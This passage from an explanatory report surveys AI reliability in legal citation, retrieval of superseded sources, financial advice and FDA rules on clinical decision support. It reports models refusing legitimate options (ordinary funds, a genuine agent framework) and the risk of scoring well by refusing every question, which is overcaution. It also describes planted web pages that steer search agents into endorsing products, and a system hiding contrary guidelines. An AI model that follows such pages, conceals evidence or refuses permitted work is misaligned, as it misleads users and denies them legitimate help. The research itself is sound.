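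On 9 October Failla ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations. The opposing lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because the offending lawyer practised alone and had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, the fees claimed correspond to about 73 hours of work, including time spent preparing the claim.

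Failla gave most weight to the lawyer's repeated refusal to check his citations after warnings, whereas Howe admitted his errors as soon as the court asked. The type of error does not explain the difference in outcome, since a misrepresented case can mislead a court as badly as an invented one and is harder to spot. Failla also wrote that the lawyer would have broken the rules by citing cases he hadn't read, even if she believed his whole account. Some courts now spell out the duty in advance. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

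### 2,334 cases and no error rate

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases. Charlotin finds cases through reader referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions at his own discretion.

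The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it gives neither the number of false citations nor the total number of citations that people produced with AI. It counts court cases, and one case may involve a single bad quotation or dozens of fake citations. It omits errors that nobody noticed, that a judge noticed but did not write about, or that a lawyer fixed before filing. The number of correct filings that people write with AI is also unknown.

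The count also varies by source. According to UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warning labels on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Comparisons between tools have the same problem. ChatGPT and other general chatbots appear in the database far more often than specialised legal products, but this may be partly because more people use them. About 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, few of whom are likely to subscribe to Westlaw. The Straits Times infers from the difference that the specialised products are more reliable. They may well be, but the counts alone don't establish this. If people used a chatbot for 40,000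 filings and a legal tool for 2,000, and 1% of each went wrong, the database could show 400 cases for the chatbot and 20 for the tool.

The recent fall in cases is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he credits the decline to better models and tools. Invented cases may be becoming rarer, but he may still find more cases from recent months, and judges may have stopped commenting on every fake. Errors may also be shifting towards kinds that are harder to notice. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that Charlotin himself has warned of risks beyond hallucination.

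Misrepresented cases could be more common than invented ones even if fewer are recorded, because they are harder to detect. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analysed 3,609 recorded errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. Suppose that courts catch 90% of invented cases, which can be detected by looking up the citation, but only 30% of misrepresented ones, which can be detected only by reading the case. There would then be about 87 misrepresented cases for every 59 invented ones.

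## Overruled precedents, recalled drugs and other superseded sources

Reading the cited cases would have exposed the errors in Farris's brief. But a lawyer who reads a case carefully can still be wrong about the law if a later court has overruled the case. Such an opinion is a superseded source, meaning a genuine document that a later one has overruled, withdrawn, amended or replaced.

Search by similarity tends to rank a superseded source above its replacement. Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a drug for high blood pressure is still approved. The drug's official label closely resembles the question because it describes the drug and the condition, while a later recall notice may contain little except lot numbers and a mention of contamination.

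### The document that controls the answer

*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) formally defines which documents a system should find in place of superseded ones. A later document supersedes an earlier one on the same subject if a written rule gives documents of the later one's type priority over documents of the earlier one's type. One such rule gives a later court ruling priority over an earlier one on the same constitutional question.

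Let A be the set of documents that an ordinary similarity search returns. Bacellar's target is

front(cl(A))

The closure, cl(A), is A plus every document in the corpus that supersedes something in A, directly or through a chain. The frontier, front, keeps only the documents in cl(A) that no other document in cl(A) supersedes.

For example, an employee of an investment firm asks whether her permission to buy a company's shares is still valid, and the search finds only the permission. The firm has since announced a blackout, which bars staff from trading those shares, and then granted this employee an emergency exception. The closure contains all three documents. The exception supersedes the blackout and the blackout supersedes the permission, so the frontier contains only the exception.

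Taking the newest document on the same subject would be simpler, but Bacellar proves a limit on how well this can work. If κ separate chains of documents share a subject, a program that uses only subjects and dates cannot tell the chains apart, and in the worst case it picks the right one at most 1/κ of the time. With two chains, and a first search that finds the old document 90% of the time, the program then succeeds at most 45% of the time. The method therefore needs written rules as well as dates.

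Under Bacellar's measure, Temporal Compliance Accuracy, a system gets credit only if its answer is right and, for every superseded document it retrieves, it also retrieves at least one that supersedes it. In the tests on real documents, this amounts to checking whether the later document is among the top five results.

### A question about a software flaw

In one of Bacellar's examples, from software security, an engineer asks, "Is the prototype pollution vulnerability in lodash still unpatched?" Lodash is a library of ready-made code for websites, and prototype pollution is a flaw that lets an attacker change properties shared by many parts of a program. The original report lists no available fix, but a release note published two months later lists one in version 4.17.12.

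The proposed method first uses a keyword search to find the report, which uses much the same words as the question. It then takes the flaw's identification number from the report's record, looks up the release note linked to that number and puts the note at the top of the results. The table compares this method with ordinary similarity search in a collection of about 2,300 documents. The right-hand column follows from the method's rules, assuming the keyword search ranks the lodash report first.

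| Position | Similarity search | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report of the lodash flaw | Release note for version 4.17.12 |
| 2 to 5 | Other documents | Release notes linked to any other reports found, then the reports |
| 420 | Release note for version 4.17.12 | – |
| Answer from the top five | Still unpatched | Fixed in version 4.17.12 |

An engineer who believes the first answer may leave the flawed version running, although a safe one has been available for months.

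Bacellar then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 159 questions of this kind. It wrongly said that the flaw was unpatched in 39.0% of answers with similarity search and 16.4% with the two-stage search. The 16.4% is surprisingly high, since the two-stage search supplied the right release note 97.5% of the time. None of the 159 release notes contains the flaw's identification number, so the model may not always have recognised that the note applied.

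All 159 flaws had been fixed, so a program that always answered "patched" would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't measure how often the two-stage method would lead a model to call an open flaw fixed, which could be the more dangerous mistake. The model also seems to have guessed or used other information, since with similarity search it answered "patched" 61.0% of the time but had the right release note for only 28.3% of the questions.

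### Security notices, court decisions and recalls

Bacellar built three collections from pairs of real documents. The table shows how often the later document was among the top five results.

| Older and later document | Pairs | Keyword search | Similarity search | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a software flaw, release note | 159 | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court decision, decision overruling it | 122 | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
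| Drug label, FDA recall notice | 500 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

Larger similarity models did not solve the problem. On the security questions, seven models of different sizes all scored below 29%, and in one family the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. Bacellar also had a language model write an imaginary release note for each question, then searched for documents resembling it. This method succeeded only 15.1% of the time.

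Keyword search did well on court decisions because a court that overrules a case names it. The two-stage method's small lead there could be due to chance, and it depends on which search Bacellar used for the first stage. The 92.6% comes from similarity search, while the other two rows use keywords. With keywords in the first stage, the two-stage method found 83.6% of the overruling decisions, fewer than keyword search alone.

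The more basic problem is that Bacellar started with known pairs and gave the second stage an index linking them. Once the first stage had found the old document, the second was certain to find the document paired with it. The high scores show how useful a complete list of links would be, but they don't show that a system can compile one.

The recall collection has two further weaknesses. First, its questions asked only whether "the drug" for some condition was still approved, without naming the drug. Many drugs treat the same condition, so the first stage often found the wrong label. Second, a recall usually removes particular lots from sale without cancelling the drug's approval. A pharmacist holding an affected lot needs to see the notice, but "yes, it is still approved" may remain the right answer. A system that treated every recall as a cancellation could lead patients to stop a medicine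 they need.

### Dates, courts and exceptions

Legal questions can also be about the past. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, gives the example of someone asking whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. An amendment added that right in 2000, so the answer is no, but the current constitutional text would suggest yes. Bacellar's frontier, which keeps only the newest valid version, would discard the earlier text that answers the question.

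A system therefore needs at least two dates for each legal text, the date it entered the official record and the date it took legal effect. A statute published in March may not apply until September, and another may apply to events before its publication. If the system stores only the publication date, it will treat the first statute as binding six months too early.

The law can also change while the text stays the same. Since 1988 Brazil's constitution has protected the presumption of innocence in the same words. In 1991 the country's Supreme Court allowed imprisonment after a failed first appeal. It required a final judgment in 2009, reversed itself in 2016 and returned to the 2009 position in 2019. In 2024 it relied on a different clause to allow immediate imprisonment for sentences imposed by juries. The 2019 rule remained in force for other cases, so a database that can label the 2019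 decision only "valid" or "superseded" would be wrong with either label.

A rule that compares only dates and subjects would also ignore court rank and jurisdiction, so it could let a trial judge's new ruling displace an older binding precedent.

De Martim proposes three conditions for legal retrieval. A system should return each passage with the surrounding provisions that give it meaning. For example, one item in Brazil's constitution names religious organisations, but the ban on taxing them appears only in the clauses above it. The system should also return the text and interpretation that applied on the date in question, or report that none did, without substituting the current version. Finally, it should be able to list the official acts that created and changed the rule, so that a reader can check them.

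To meet these conditions, the database would follow the law's own structure and record each amendment or ruling as a separate event. The paper derives these design requirements from legal theory and does not compare the accuracy of existing systems.

### *Casey* after *Dobbs*

An answer based on the right documents can still overstate what they establish. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes judging each important legal claim by its "warrant". A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, is current on the relevant date and has the legal status that the answer gives it. A check for misquoted or misread cases would not cover the last three conditions.

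One of their test questions asks whether the undue-burden test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. In that 1992 decision, the US Supreme Court held that states could not place an undue burden on the right to an abortion. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Casey* in 2022. The researchers wrote three answers and labelled them as follows.

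| Answer, in summary | Source exists | Source is on topic | Source supports the statement | Claim has warrant | Response is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, under *Casey* | Pass | Pass | Partial | Fail | Fail |
| The subject is too controversial to summarise | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No, *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, but state law may differ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

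The first answer would pass an ordinary citation check, because *Casey* is real and established the test. The second answer makes no false legal claim, so the researchers score its suitability separately; otherwise, a system could do well by refusing every question. The third answer needs its final clause because *Dobbs* settled only the federal constitutional question. A system that marked every abortion ruling before 2022 as superseded would discard state decisions that rest on state constitutions.

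For a full evaluation, the researchers propose seven labels for the relation between a claim and a source: direct support, support by inference, partial support, contradiction, no address (the source covers the topic but not the claim), out of scope and unsettled. The label depends on which source the evaluator pairs with the claim. The claim that the *Casey* test still applies would be out of scope if paired with *Casey*, because that decision no longer had force in 2026, but contradicted if paired with *Dobbs*. An evaluator who checks only the sources cited in an answer could miss the contradiction.

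The researchers tested their labels on 18 answers to six questions, containing 42 claim-source pairs. They wrote the answers themselves and chose the questions to bring out the differences between labels. The exercise shows that the labels can separate these errors, but it doesn't measure how often real models make them. The researchers estimate that a first set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

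### Altered European laws

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union law. Each question was about how one legal act affected another, such as by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The models answered first without documents, then with the correct texts, and then with altered versions.

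The alterations changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relation between the acts, and suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed models to disregard documents that seemed misleading. The last column shows accuracy on medical exam questions with similarly altered background texts.

| Model | Law, no documents | Law, correct texts | Law, altered texts | Medicine, altered texts |
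|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

Random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Six of the seven models scored lower than that when given altered legal texts, so the alterations were leading them to particular wrong answers. Gemini's score fell from 98.8% to 7.1% on questions about express repeal.

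The results are more encouraging for retrieval when models are given the correct texts. Most models worked out the legal effect at least 79% of the time when they had both the older and the later act. Six of the seven did at least as well on implied repeal, where a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it, as on express repeal, although Molfetta and colleagues single out implied repeal as especially hard.

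Molfetta and colleagues conclude that law is more vulnerable than medicine to misleading authority. Their figures don't consistently support this, since four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. They also report that larger models defer more to false authority. The legal results loosely fit that pattern, but the better explanation may be that models that make good use of correct documents also follow altered ones more closely. Llama made the least use of the correct texts, and its performance fell the least when the texts were altered.

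"Sycophancy" may also be a harsh word for this behaviour. The altered texts showed no sign of tampering, and the models' own knowledge was wrong on 30% to 56% of the questions. A lawyer with an unreliable memory of a statute would also trust the printed text. The practical protection is to check the text against the official record before giving it to the model.

### Missing links and disputed replacements

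Official records are often incomplete. Bacellar tried OSV.dev, a public database of software flaws, on the security collection. Even when given the correct identification numbers, it returned entries for only 23 of the 159 flaws. Lawyers have long used citators, services that track how later decisions treat a case. Bacellar did not test Shepard's, one of the best known, because it requires a subscription, so the legal results lack a comparison with the tool lawyers already use.

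Even with good records, a model that writes its own database query can fail to exclude repealed versions, and the result will look normal. To prevent this, *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) specifies a fixed set of operations, such as retrieving the version of a provision valid on a given date. The language model selects from these operations and writes the final answer, but it does not determine which version was in force. The results still depend on the quality of the underlying records, and the paper does not test the accuracy of its specification.

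A new statute may conflict with an old one without mentioning it, and lawyers may disagree about whether the old one survives until a court decides. A database cannot settle that dispute. De Martim recommends that a system either wait for an authoritative decision or refer the question to a person. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label a claim about the old statute's status "unsettled" and credit a model for pointing out the conflict. If the system guesses wrong, a client may rely on a right that has been repealed or give up one that is still in force.

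## Financial advice built on web pages and client answers

A lawyer can often check an answer against an official record of the law. Financial advice, by contrast, depends on evidence about both the product and the client, and a fault in either can make a recommendation unsuitable. The web page describing a fund may be false. Even if the page is accurate, the fund may not suit a client who needs the money next year, or who overstated their appetite for risk because markets had just risen.

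*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom report using language models for financial guidance.

### Planted pages that promote a product

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted web pages lead a search agent to recommend a product. A search agent is a model that runs its own web searches and writes an answer from the results. The researchers tested 13 models on 44 questions, 11 of them about finance, such as how to compare funds or choose an investment strategy. They gave the agents saved results from real Google searches and added fabricated pages promoting a target product or service, without putting anything on the live web. They tested each question with six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 66 finance cases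 per model.

An answer counted as an endorsement if it recommended the target or treated it as a legitimate option for the user's goal, even if it also said "consult a financial advisor." This seems right, since a standard disclaimer would stop few readers from buying. An answer that rejected the target or never mentioned it did not count. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, although it was also one of the models under test. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it completely on a sample of its own answers.

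In finance, the agents endorsed the target in 45 of 858 cases, or 5.2%, the lowest rate of the four subjects. The rates for the others were 6.9% for health, 19.3% for legal services and 22.0% for consumer technology. The finance rate varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus never endorsed the target, while Gemini 3.5 Flash endorsed it in 15.2% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 24.2%. Those two models produced 26 of the 45 endorsements.

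Counting endorsements may understate the problem, because an answer could, for example, adopt an inflated return as a planning assumption without naming the fund behind it. The judge also scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer towards the planted claim. Of the 813 finance answers that did not endorse the target, 75 had moved at least 0.3 further than the same model's answer based on clean search results. Finance had more of these shifts than any other subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed only one target in finance, but its answers shifted in 14 other cases. Some of the shifts may be ordinary variation between runs.

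In the experiment, the agent's first search always returned planted pages, so the rates describe what happens once an agent has retrieved such pages. In real use, that may happen rarely or often.

Chen and colleagues tried two changes on three of the more vulnerable models. In the first, they instructed the models to scrutinise sources, find two or three independent ones before accepting a claim, and treat web content as potentially hostile. In the second, they ran the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, with nearly default settings. They reported the results only for all four subjects combined.

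| Model | Finance, no defence | All subjects, no defence | All subjects, instructions | All subjects, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.5% | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.1% | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The instructions helped every model, but Gemini still endorsed the target about a quarter of the time. One likely reason is that models can't easily tell whether sources are independent. Agents endorsed products more often when several planted pages agreed, even though the pages had a common origin. Medical reviewers had the same difficulty with Boldt's many papers on starch. The researchers recommend software that checks where sources come from and whether they depend on each other, but they did not test this.

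A model can also resist false pages by distrusting anything unfamiliar. A separate test covered add-ons for AI agents. In eight of ten cases with no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected either OpenClaw, which is genuine, or the option of using an add-on for it. A financial adviser with that habit would turn clients away from legitimate new products.

### Recognising a fraud from its description

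Models did much better in an experiment on investment fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) gave seven models 12 investment proposals. Three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legal, and six were frauds or had returns that no legitimate fund could plausibly produce. In half of the 3,360 conversations, the investor was already enthusiastic about the proposal. A sample of 1,201 American adults played the adviser in the same scenarios. The table shows how often each group endorsed the investment at the start.

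| Proposal | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Risky but legal | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent or implausible | 0% | 13–14% |

The investor's enthusiasm did not weaken the models' first warnings. When the investor pushed back, 16% to 26% of people reported dropping their warning, depending on the type of fraud and the investor's opening message. The models dropped theirs in 0% to 8% of cases. They moved from declining to endorse an investment to endorsing it in only 9 of 3,350 observations. GPT-4o mini was the weakest under pressure, and the strength of its warnings fell by 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

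The 0% in the last row is partly because the models were reluctant to recommend any investment, since they also declined to endorse more than half of the ordinary funds. But they gave almost no warnings about the ordinary funds and strong warnings about the frauds, so they could tell the two apart. The people were members of the public, so the result doesn't show that models detect fraud better than professional advisers.

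The two experiments' results don't conflict, because the tasks were different. In Powdthavee's experiment, the evidence of fraud was mostly in the proposal itself, such as a 40% annual return with no ups and downs. The model could compare the proposal with what it had learned in training, and it saw no documents supporting the scheme. In the search experiment, the user asked an open question and the planted pages supplied false evidence in the product's favour. The researchers had written the pages to look as credible as real results, so the model had to doubt its sources without an impossible number as a clue. Luo and colleagues similarly found that models given false documents flagged impossible claims far more often than plausible ones.

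Powdthavee's results are consistent with this. The models' first warnings were weaker for proposals whose returns were merely implausible, where no single detail revealed the fraud. Neither experiment gave models a fraudulent proposal along with planted pages praising it, which would be a more direct test.

### The client facts that models use

Even when the product is genuine, advice can fail if the model ignores most of what the client has said. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) use "heuristic collapse" to describe advice that appears to consider a client's whole situation but depends mainly on one or two facts.

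The researchers created 1,000 fictional clients, varying their age, income, savings, debt, dependants, time horizon, risk tolerance and other details almost independently. Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 products. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the allocations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions. The table shows the contribution of stated risk tolerance to the predicted share in equities (company shares and funds that hold them).

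| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

A client's willingness to take risk may exceed their capacity for it. A 63-year-old who will spend her savings on a house next year should not hold mostly shares, even if she calls herself an aggressive investor. Searching the web did not reliably help. It led the three GPT-5.4 models to build more diversified portfolios, but also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

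Advice that depends mainly on one fact about the client is not always flawed, however. For tax-advantaged accounts, the strongest predictor was whether the client had an education goal, which is sensible because one of the products is a college savings plan. Ross and Lo also had no correct portfolio for comparison, so they could show what the advice depended on but not how often it was bad.

Choukhmane and colleagues report more favourable results. They used requests for advice written by about 1,000 American adults and simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's answers. Most people would have followed standard economic theory more closely than they do now, with larger savings and diversified funds. The advice varied with age, and the share in equities would have fallen after 45. It also varied with gender, which arguably should not matter. When the researchers added a statement of gender,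 such as "I am a man", to otherwise identical requests, the model recommended more equities for men than for women.

### The same client, asked twice

Heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance matters more because people's answers can change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American household survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Respondents chose from four answers, ranging from no risk to substantial risk, and 41% gave a different answer the second time.

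The researchers turned 800 of these households into client profiles. They asked seven models what percentage of each client's financial assets should be in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. All other facts stayed at their 2007 values. The recommended share changed by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among clients whose answer had changed, the average change was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical request changed the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models explains little of the difference.

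Some change is reasonable, since the answer carries real information about the client. To estimate how much, the researchers used a standard correction for unreliable measurements:

estimated attitude = m + λ × (x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

x is the client's answer, and m is the answer expected from the client's other facts. The reliability ρ is the proportion of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude, estimated from the correlation between the two surveys. R² is the proportion of that variation in answers that the other facts predict. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, λ is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. An adviser should therefore treat a one-level change in the answer as a change of about a third of a level in attitude.

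One sample client in the paper is 46, earns $43,000 a year, has $37,000 in financial assets and chose "average" risk, which is level 2 of 4. Suppose the client's other facts predict an answer of 1.8, and the client chooses level 3 on a second visit. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its advice by an average of 28.5 points per level. The table applies that average to this client as an illustration.

| | Taking the answer at face value | Discounting it for reliability |
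|---|---|---|
| Attitude on first visit | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Attitude on second visit | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Change in share held in stocks | 28.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Money moved into stocks | $10,545 | $3,480 |

The discounted column assumes that Gemini's response to a perfectly reliable answer would be 28.5 points per level. To check this, Bakshi and colleagues told the models that people almost always give the same answer when asked again. Five of the seven, including Gemini, responded about as strongly as they had without being told, which suggests that they treat the answer as almost fully reliable by default. The seven models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the correction would justify, measured against their response to a "reliable" answer.

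That ratio depends heavily on the reliability, ρ. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. If the true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than any single-question estimate the researchers know of, six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the benchmark. The benchmark tests whether a model is consistent with its own view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, and that view may be wrong. The researchers did not measure whether any client lost money.

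Warning the models that the answer was unreliable reduced the changes in advice for most models, but clients who had refused all financial risk were then advised to hold an average of 22% in stocks, up from 4%. For a client who meant the answer, this would override a clear instruction.

Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, the client's answer changed by one level and the adviser asked whether the change was deliberate. When the client said it was a mistake, the models' advice moved by 1.9 points on average, compared with 33.5 points when nobody asked. When the client confirmed the change, the models responded fully to it. Real clients would often reply more vaguely than the script, and a deployed system would have to detect the change before it could ask.

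### Suitability duties and general chatbots

Financial regulation covers both kinds of evidence. In the United States, brokers who recommend investments to retail customers must follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest. They must use reasonable care to understand a product's risks, rewards and costs, and must have a reasonable basis to believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers. They must also have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the best interest of the particular customer, given facts such as age, finances, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. Investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, which also requires advice in the client's best interest.

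In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a firm that makes a personal recommendation to understand the product and collect the information it needs about the client. This includes the client's knowledge and experience, goals, willingness to take risk and ability to bear losses. The recommendation must suit the client on all of these.

A broker who relied on a few promotional pages would struggle to show a reasonable basis for recommending the product. Advice based almost entirely on the client's answer to a risk question would be hard to defend under the duty to the individual client. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that suitability assessments should include how much the advice would change if the client answered the question again, though they do not claim that current rules require this.

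These duties depend on who gives the advice and what it covers. A bank or broker that uses a language model to advise its customers is still bound by them. The company behind a general chatbot is usually not registered as a broker or investment adviser, so in practice its users don't get the same protection. US law is less clear about subscription chatbots that give personal advice on securities. The definition of an investment adviser covers businesses paid to give advice about securities, and its exception for publishers is meant for impersonal advice.

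UK regulation of investment advice mainly concerns particular investments. Suggesting that someone keep 60% of their savings in shares names no particular investment, so on its own it normally falls outside the rules, even when the suggestion comes from a person. A chatbot that recommends a named fund is a harder case. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, makes recommendations to the regulator on such questions. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review describes general-purpose models as shaping consumers' decisions while operating outside the "perimeter", the boundary of what the FCA regulates.

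The review asked the FCA to study whether to move the boundary within three to six months, and then to amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law or leave the rules as they are. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the study would cover people's use of general AI tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt.

Extending the rules could have a drawback, because many people have no regulated adviser to turn to. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional regulated advice, while roughly a quarter trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial guidance. Few of them realise that they will not be able to use the formal complaints and compensation routes if the guidance is bad.

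## Clinician review in US device rules and Kenyan clinics

People who take financial guidance from a chatbot usually have nobody to check it. In medicine, a clinician often reads a system's answer before treating the patient and could catch a badly supported recommendation. US law exempts some medical software from device regulation partly on this assumption. The lawyers filed citations they had never read, which is some reason to doubt it, and studies from a chain of Kenyan clinics provide more direct evidence.

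### The four criteria

The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Its maker may then need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. The law sets four criteria, and the FDA (2026) explains in guidance how it interprets them. In short, the developer must intend the software:

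1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results, peer-reviewed studies or practice guidelines
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
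4. to enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient

A product that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA does not assess it as one before doctors use it. The clinician's review is then the main protection against a bad recommendation. The fourth criterion concerns whether the developer intends to make that review possible. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether clinicians carry out the review or catch errors when they do, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability.

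The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. In September the agency's web page still listed the January version as final. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the statute.

The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion identify their sources and make them available, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. The inputs behind a recommendation should not "omit material information". The output should also identify missing patient data and present the facts that matter most to the decision first. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies counts as a device because it doesn't give doctors the full study reports or show which studies best match the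 patient. Linking only to an abstract might fall short for the same reason.

Doctors also need time to read the sources. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The agency considers this bias worse in urgent situations, so software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm remains a device.

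The 2022 guidance placed time pressure under the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar for the FDA, that it has moved to the fourth. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach is unchanged and the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical". A sepsis alarm clearly involves such a decision, but a doctor's question about which fluid to give the same patient could be harder to classify.

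### An answer that cites one of two guidelines

Suppose a doctor asks a RAG system whether to prescribe a drug for a patient whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 134. Guideline A recommends a drug from 130. Guideline B, from an equally respected organisation, recommends waiting until 140. The system retrieves both, tells the doctor to start treatment, and cites only guideline A, with its date. (The guidelines are invented.)

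The answer meets the first two criteria. A single blood pressure reading is not a signal or pattern, and practice guidelines are a standard example of medical information. A page from the open web would be less likely to qualify, because the FDA expects other medical information to have been independently checked for accuracy and reliability. That requirement would exclude the bixonimania preprints, but it might not have excluded Boldt's trials before their retraction, since the FDA accepts peer-reviewed studies as a category.

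A system that gives only one course of action may not meet the third criterion, because the FDA considers a specific treatment directive to go beyond supporting a professional's decision. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but if two respected guidelines disagree, that suggests both options may be appropriate. Listing both would carry less regulatory risk for the developer and be more useful to the doctor.

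The missing guideline matters most for the fourth criterion. The doctor can open guideline A, find the threshold and confirm that 134 is above it. The source is genuine and current, and the system has applied it correctly. After reviewing the stated basis for the recommendation, the doctor still doesn't know that guideline B exists.

None of the FDA's examples involves two conflicting guidelines. The agency's wording about omitting material information fits this case better than a reading that requires showing the doctor only the basis for the recommendation, because guideline B would lead some doctors to wait. A developer could argue for the narrower reading on the grounds that guideline B was not part of that basis, but a system could then pass by concealing the evidence against its own answer.

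Omissions may be the most common kind of error. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), which argues against letting models assess patients unsupervised, cites a test of 4,249 patient-management decisions in which omissions made up 76.6% of the models' errors. Checking the sources a model cites is a poor way to find what the model left out.

Models also often fail to flag important missing facts about the patient. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. Models given the complete history classed 5.2% of cases as not yet possible to decide. With only a fifth of the history, this rose to just 13.8%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will meet the FDA's recommendation to point out missing data unless software checks for it.

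### 115 harmful responses in sixteen clinics

Penda Health, a private company, runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe independently. Its AI Consult tool sends a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the clinician the model's advice.

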